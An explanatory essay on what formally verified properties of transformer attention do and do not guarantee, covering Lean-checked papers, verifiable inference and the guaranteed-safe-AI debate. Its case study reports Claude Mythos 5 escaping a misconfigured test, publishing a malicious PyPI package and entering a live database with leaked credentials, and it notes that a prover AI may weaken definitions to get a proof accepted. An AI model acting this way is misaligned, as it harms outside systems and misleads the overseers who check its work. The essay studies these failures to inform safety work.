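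Coppola's main theorem raises a similar problem. Coppola builds the graph from the transformer's computation, so the two sides of the equation are the same by construction, and describes the proof as definitional. Coppola argues that the theorem is still not trivial because it identifies this computation as belief propagation, which nobody designed transformers to perform.

That defence would be stronger if the definition of weighted belief propagation excluded something. Take two independent pieces of evidence that, starting from even odds, support a statement with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Bayes' rule combines them into

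(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.727

The formula in the theorem gives this result when w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0. With w₀ = 2, w₁ = −1 and b = 0, it gives 0.96, because the negative weight turns evidence against the statement into evidence for it. Under the theorem, this still counts as weighted belief propagation. The theorem holds for all weights, including random ones, so no experiment on a trained model could contradict it.

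Another theorem in the paper excludes far more. It states that a sigmoid transformer can compute exact probabilities for every input only if w₀ = w₁ = 1, b = 0, and its attention matrices have a particular pattern. There is no reason to expect the usual training to produce exactly these weights, so the theorem suggests that most transformers do not perform exact Bayesian inference.

### Prose that claims more than the theorem

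Coppola's title is broader than the formal result. The theorem covers only sigmoid activations, and the paper limits the literal claim to that case. A Bayesian network also differs from belief propagation. The network is a model of how probabilities depend on one another, and belief propagation is an algorithm that runs on such models. On graphs with loops, the algorithm may never converge, or may converge to a wrong answer. Performing one round of it therefore doesn't make a transformer's internal numbers probabilities.

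The abstract also states that "Hallucination is not a bug that scaling can fix" and ends the same paragraph by saying that Lean has verified it. The Lean theorem behind this passage concerns a machine with n internal states. Each input symbol acts on the machine as a function from states to states, and there are only nⁿ such functions, so a machine with two states can respond to symbols in at most four different ways. The theorem contains no language model, no notion of truth and no measure of scale. The paper connects this count to hallucination by an argument in prose, and it uses "hallucination" first for a belief that differs from the true probability and later for a token with no corresponding concept.

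Basu's subtitle promises "Formally Verified Bounds" for compressed transformers. The appendix lists twelve Lean theorems, and four of them concern bounded linear maps, such as multiplication by a weight matrix. One of these is

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − y‖

Attention contains matrix multiplications but is not linear, and dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that could replace ‖f‖. Most of the other theorems are inequalities between numbers. For example, `nonlinear_composition_bound` states that ε₁K + ε₂ ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂)K when K ≥ 1, and it doesn't involve any function. Basu acknowledges that the formal guarantees cover individual matrix multiplications, not whole layers.

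The paper also reports that its bounds were never violated in more than 14,000 configurations of GPT-2 Small. Each check compared the error of one matrix multiplication with a bound that the theorem already guarantees in exact arithmetic. Passing these checks shows that the code and the rounding caused no problems, but it is little evidence that the model still predicts well. Its predictions can become useless even when every bound on a single matrix holds. In one experiment, crudely compressing one of 468 matrices raised perplexity from 23 to 459,927.

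The title of *Power law graph attention* calls it an "exact generalization" of ordinary attention. The corresponding checked theorem states that setting G to the identity matrix gives the ordinary scores, since QIKᵀ = QKᵀ. The introduction says the phrase means only this, and that the paper does not prove the larger family can represent more functions or performs better.

### What audits, comparator and reviewers can catch

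An axiom audit catches unfinished proofs and unusual axioms, but none of the mismatches above. The theorem about contracting maps in *Power law graph attention* passes the audit because its assumption is a hypothesis in the statement, not an axiom. Stating the assumption there is good practice because readers can see it, but someone still has to check whether any trained model satisfies it.

Comparator checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. It would reject an easier theorem submitted under the same name, provided that the trusted file also fixes the definitions. Otherwise, a submission could redefine softmax as a plain average and still pass. If the trusted statement is wrong, comparator will still accept a proof of it. For example, a reviewer who approved `RowsAgree` as a definition of causality would receive a valid proof that the empty decoder is causal.

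Prose can claim more than Lean checked. Tables of coverage, like the one in *Power law graph attention*, address this by showing whether Lean checked all, part or none of each claim. But people write these tables by hand, and a wrong entry would not cause an error in Lean. Wei and colleagues ran into the same problem when a hand-written label in their chain of bounds turned out to be wrong.

Test cases can expose a bad definition before anyone tries to prove a theorem about it. A definition of causality should include a decoder that treats each token separately and exclude one that mixes in later tokens. The Lean code for *Power law graph attention* contains both examples. It is also useful to prove that at least one object satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses, because a theorem with contradictory hypotheses applies to nothing. Such a proof doesn't show that a trained model satisfies them,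 which takes measurement or a separate proof.

Expert review can in principle catch any of these problems. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. If the function depends only on how many bits are 1, the answer is the number of times its value changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Testing whether exactly one of two bits is 1 takes two heads, because the function's value is 0, 1 and 0 for counts of 0, 1 and 2. Testing whether an odd number of n bits are 1 takes n heads.

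A Lean expert checked that each formal statement matched the paper's claim in meaning, assumptions and scope. The model has one attention layer, no feed-forward network and vectors of unlimited length, so the results don't show that a deep language model needs 100 heads to find the parity of 100 bits.

### When AI writes both the statement and the proof

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the formal work in that study. It spent about nine and a half hours developing the theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical language, with no human input after the first prompt. It then wrote the Lean version in another 22 minutes. People chose which theorems to keep, compared the statements with the intended claims and reorganized the code.

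It matters little who wrote a proof if the proof kernel checks it, but the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. An AI system told to deliver a finished Lean proof can succeed by adding a convenient hypothesis or weakening a definition, and it may do so without intending to mislead. If the same system also writes the paper, it can repeat its misreading of the problem there. The paper and the Lean code will then agree, so a reviewer who only compares the two will miss the error.

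A second model can help catch a mismatch between a theorem and its description if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Power law graph attention* used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to draft the text, proofs and Lean code, then GPT-5.6 Sol to help check the definitions and the scope of the claims. No one has measured how often two such models overlook the same mismatch.

People can also define the problem before the AI starts. Viswanathan and colleagues put considerable effort into specifying the problem and the model of attention, so that they had a fixed standard for judging the results. They found the record of the run, which contains 949 tool calls, hard to inspect, but a reviewer can check the final theorems without reading it. The reviewer needs the theorem statements and every definition they depend on, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

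The reviewer also has to judge whether a result is worth stating. During the run, the AI proposed a new bound but later withdrew it because an existing bound was stronger. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the new bound. The researchers say they might add comparator in future work, but they would still have to make this judgment themselves.

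## What would verified attention properties guarantee about a deployed model?

Verified attention properties would guarantee that a deployed model computes attention as defined, but almost nothing about how the model behaves. They can rule out certain software faults and certain flows of information within the model. Researchers disagree about whether formal methods can also guarantee how an AI system affects the world.

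### The same theorem for safe and harmful models

A theorem that holds for every choice of trained weights holds for a random model, a well-trained model and a harmful one, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let T be the statement that a model's attention weights sum to one. T has probability 1 if the model is safe and probability 1 if it is harmful, so

P(safe | T) / P(harmful | T) = P(safe) / P(harmful)

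Whatever odds a person gave before reading the proof, the odds afterwards are the same.

Some weight-specific results have the same weakness. Suppose a model ends by choosing between two output tokens, "stop" and "attack", and its last matrix has one row for each. Swapping the two rows reverses every decision but leaves the attention weights, the network's Lipschitz constant and the size of every margin unchanged. So a certificate that the first model's answer is stable within some radius also holds for the second, with the answers exchanged. To distinguish the two models, a specification must state which answer is correct.

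### A test case: the 2026 intrusions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

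None of this behaviour would have violated a theorem about attention. As long as the software worked correctly, every row of attention weights summed to one, and raising a score raised the matching weight. A violation would have meant the code had a bug, and the intrusions could happen without a bug.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs of the model's actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

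Normalization means that new tokens take some attention weight from old ones, but it doesn't determine how much, because that depends on the scores. This limits what it can explain about a model's behavior. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns came after it. The drop may be related to attention, but normalization doesn't predict it. A head could give the reminder 90% of its attention after three turns or 0.01%, and the weights would sum to one either way.

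### Attention weights as an explanation

Normalization makes attention weights positive and makes them sum to one, which limits the size of a head's output. It doesn't justify treating the weights as an explanation of the output, because very different weights can produce the same output. With the values 0, 1 and 2, for example, the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) both give an output of 1.

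At realistic sizes, many more attention patterns produce the same output. If a head has 1,000 keys and 64-dimensional values, fixing its output imposes 64 linear equations on the attention weights, and normalization adds one more. The weights can still vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output. Later layers receive only the output, so they compute the same result for all of these patterns.

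A model can also attend to text that it doesn't use. *Sightline* describes a program whose prompt contained a user's query and a delimiter, which separates parts of the text. The query alone determined the answer, but the model attended to the delimiter too, so attention-based methods wrongly reported that the delimiter had influenced the output.

### Scores and meaning

Someone worried about the intrusions might want a different kind of monotonicity, in which the model becomes less likely to attack a system as the evidence that the system is real gets stronger. The softmax theorem doesn't guarantee this. It covers the case where one score rises while the others stay the same, and a score has no fixed meaning, so a higher score need not represent stronger evidence that a system is real.

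Anthropic's replays came close to testing the desired property. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, the researchers added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. The evidence had clearly reached the model's written reasoning, so a proof that information could flow from the evidence to the output would have been correct but unhelpful.

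An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every replay, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. An attention head's output changes when it gives such a statement more weight, but the rest of the network determines whether the model stops, continues or only mentions the risk.

### Small changes and whole words

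A Lipschitz bound covers small movements of the embedding vectors, but users change whole tokens. The average certified radii for Huang and colleagues' three-layer text classifiers were 0.14 and 0.28. BERT-like models commonly start training with random embeddings whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.02. At those classifiers' width of 256, two such vectors are typically

0.02 × √(2 × 256) ≈ 0.45

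apart, which is 1.6 to 3.2 times the certified radii. If normalization has already scaled the coordinates to a typical size of 1, the distance is about 22.6. Training changes these distances and can bring related words closer together, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale. But it suggests that most of these certificates don't cover replacing one word with an unrelated one.

If only one token can be replaced, running the model on every alternative in a 50,000-token vocabulary is simpler than a proof and gives an exact answer. Two free positions require 2.5 billion runs and ten require about 10⁴⁷, so a proof becomes necessary when several tokens can change, which is also where certified regions are hardest to extend. Inserting a word such as "not" adds another difficulty because it changes the text's length, and the distance ‖x − y‖ in the Lipschitz definition is then undefined unless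 one first chooses how to align the two texts.

Stability isn't always desirable either. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 0 is as stable as possible, but it gives the same output for every input. "This server is in scope" and "this server is out of scope" differ very little, yet a safe model must respond to the difference. A certificate that its action was the same for both would prove that it doesn't take the rule into account.

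### What the theorems do exclude

A theorem about masking or padding rules out whole classes of bugs, including those described earlier, if it applies to the code that runs. A proof that also covers the cache rules out errors from stale entries.

Such faults can be hard to notice. Wei and colleagues report that on 25 June 2026 silent cache corruption disrupted AI agents on one of their production machines. The cache still had a valid structure and the model kept producing text, so the only symptom was that the agents completed fewer tasks.

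When a theorem rules out a behavior, it helps that the theorem also holds for harmful models. Suppose an assistant reads an email, stored in a fixed number of positions, and then chooses a tool. If the mask blocks every chain of attention from the email to the positions where the model makes that choice, the choice is the same for every possible email. The proof is the same as for causal masks, and it holds even if an attacker trained the model.

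The drawback of such a guarantee is that the assistant can't choose a tool based on what the email asks for. The guarantee also covers only paths inside the network. If the assistant writes a summary of the email and then reads it when choosing a tool, the email's information still reaches that choice as ordinary text.

Monitoring tools can have proved properties as well. Wei and colleagues check a compressed cache while the model runs, and some of their checks have a small probability of being wrong. To keep the total probability for one request below a limit δ, they allow the checks, in order, δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. The amount for check number i, counting from zero, is

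δ/((i + 1)(i + 2)) = δ/(i + 1) − δ/(i + 2)

Neighbouring terms cancel, so after n checks the total is δ · n/(n + 1). This total never reaches δ, however long the request runs. Lean has checked this rule.

A simpler monitor samples random cache entries. If 1% of entries are corrupt and the monitor checks 64 per round, it misses all the corrupt ones in a round with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. Eight rounds are enough to find at least one with 99% probability. Both guarantees concern only the integrity of the model's memory, so a model with an intact cache would satisfy them even while attacking a server.

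### Proving which model ran

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't see what runs at the other end. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, lowering the numerical precision or shortening the hidden reasoning. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, presents a system for verifiable inference, which lets a customer check that a response came from the advertised model. It works in four steps:

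1. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them.
2. The model runs as usual while the software records intermediate results.
3. After the response, the provider commits to this record. A cryptographic function of that commitment then selects random pieces of the computation, so the provider can't choose which ones to reveal.
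4. The provider proves that each selected piece agrees with the committed weights to within the permitted rounding error. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it doesn't disclose the weights or hidden text.

If a fraction σ of the computation, measured by compute, is wrong, the probability that all k samples miss the error is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting a wrong computation past the check at least once.

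At the default threshold, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response without violating the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. Song argues that realistic ways of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, affect far more than half of the computation. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, took about 450 seconds on a GPU in a mode with fewer samples and a weaker guarantee.

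Lean has checked 28 modules of the supporting theory, including a part on causal masking. The guarantee covers the model's identity, not its behaviour. If Mythos 5's run had come with such proofs, they would have shown that Mythos 5 did choose to upload the package. Song also excludes whether information from external tools is true, and cases where the model itself cuts its reasoning short. Safety classifiers that run alongside the model would need their own commitments.

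The main safety benefit is indirect. A safety evaluation covers one particular model, and verifiable inference could show that customers receive that model and not an untested substitute.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal aims at guarantees about what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

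- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks every output before it takes effect. Without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. Most attention theorems are even narrower because they concern a value computed partway through the network.

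The argument for this approach starts from the fact that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain, and an attacker may search harder than the testers did. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The intrusions support their point about testing, since Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate them in its pre-release tests.

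Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world's complexity does not rule out modelling it, because a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible.

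The formula also implies that longer tasks require a smaller ε for the same guarantee. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. With ε = 0.001, a proof covering that many actions would guarantee safety with a probability of only 15%. A 99% guarantee would require an ε of about five in a million.

### Objections about models and specifications

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the Perseverance lander's software before it reached Mars in 2021. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the verification did not address the rest.

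Guarantees are harder to obtain in biology, where one proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to prove that a machine that makes DNA cannot produce anything dangerous. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees will not arrive soon for the threats that matter most. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library adds that a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality.

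One commenter on Dickson's post replied that the argument addresses a stronger claim than the one being made, since proving that a machine won't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. In the discussion on LessWrong, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could then supply a design and a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof.

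Another participant in that discussion pointed out that, even in a purely digital world, proving that a program never harms some other system is much harder than proving that it behaves as intended. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, and no specification can list every such bug.

The intrusions involved registering an email address and publishing a package, which are both ordinary uses of public services. A rule against harmful uses would have to define harm to everyone else's systems, whereas a rule against contacting any machine outside the test is easy to write. Formal methods are therefore better suited to containing a system than to defining good behaviour.

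Some critics expect the limits to be permanent. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental barriers, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, and Omohundro proposes building systems that avoid them. This approach does not help with the informal concepts, such as harm, that a specification has to capture.

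The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected AI systems to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026 and thought verification would then take little effort. AI agents have since written Lean proofs for FlashAttention kernels, so he was largely right about the proofs. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving. He doubted whether it would also supply accurate world models and specifications, and proofs about GPU kernels don't show whether it can.

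Dickson's last objection was that a customer cannot know whether a proof applies to the system they are connected to. Verifiable inference partly answers this for models served over the internet. It doesn't help with a physical machine, whose circuits might differ from the design in the proof.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The proposal still has strong supporters. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another of its authors, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. Using addition as his example, he describes a method that extracts the algorithm a small network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves that code correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that sound world models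 remain hard to build.

The largest change came from ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple led its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme until 2026. The programme had aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Its new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned phase on physical systems such as energy grids and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. The agency says AI advanced faster than expected, which disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

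The programme now aims to have AI systems produce verified software and hardware. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. He says a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. The aim is to take verified products out of containment, rather than to prove the large model safe. These products can include small, single-purpose neural networks, which are closer to the size current verifiers can handle.

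This plan is close to what Dickson expected formal methods to achieve, which was more reliable code for important infrastructure. The remaining disagreement is about how much safety it provides. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Explicit code won't match machine learning at every task, and a simple loop that carries out a tool's suggestions turns the tool into an agent.

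Anthropic believes the 2026 intrusions would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The cause was a configuration error, and a verified firewall might not have helped, because a firewall that provably enforces its rules will also enforce a rule that lets all traffic through. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to check. Anthropic also concludes that the model itself should behave well when isolation fails.
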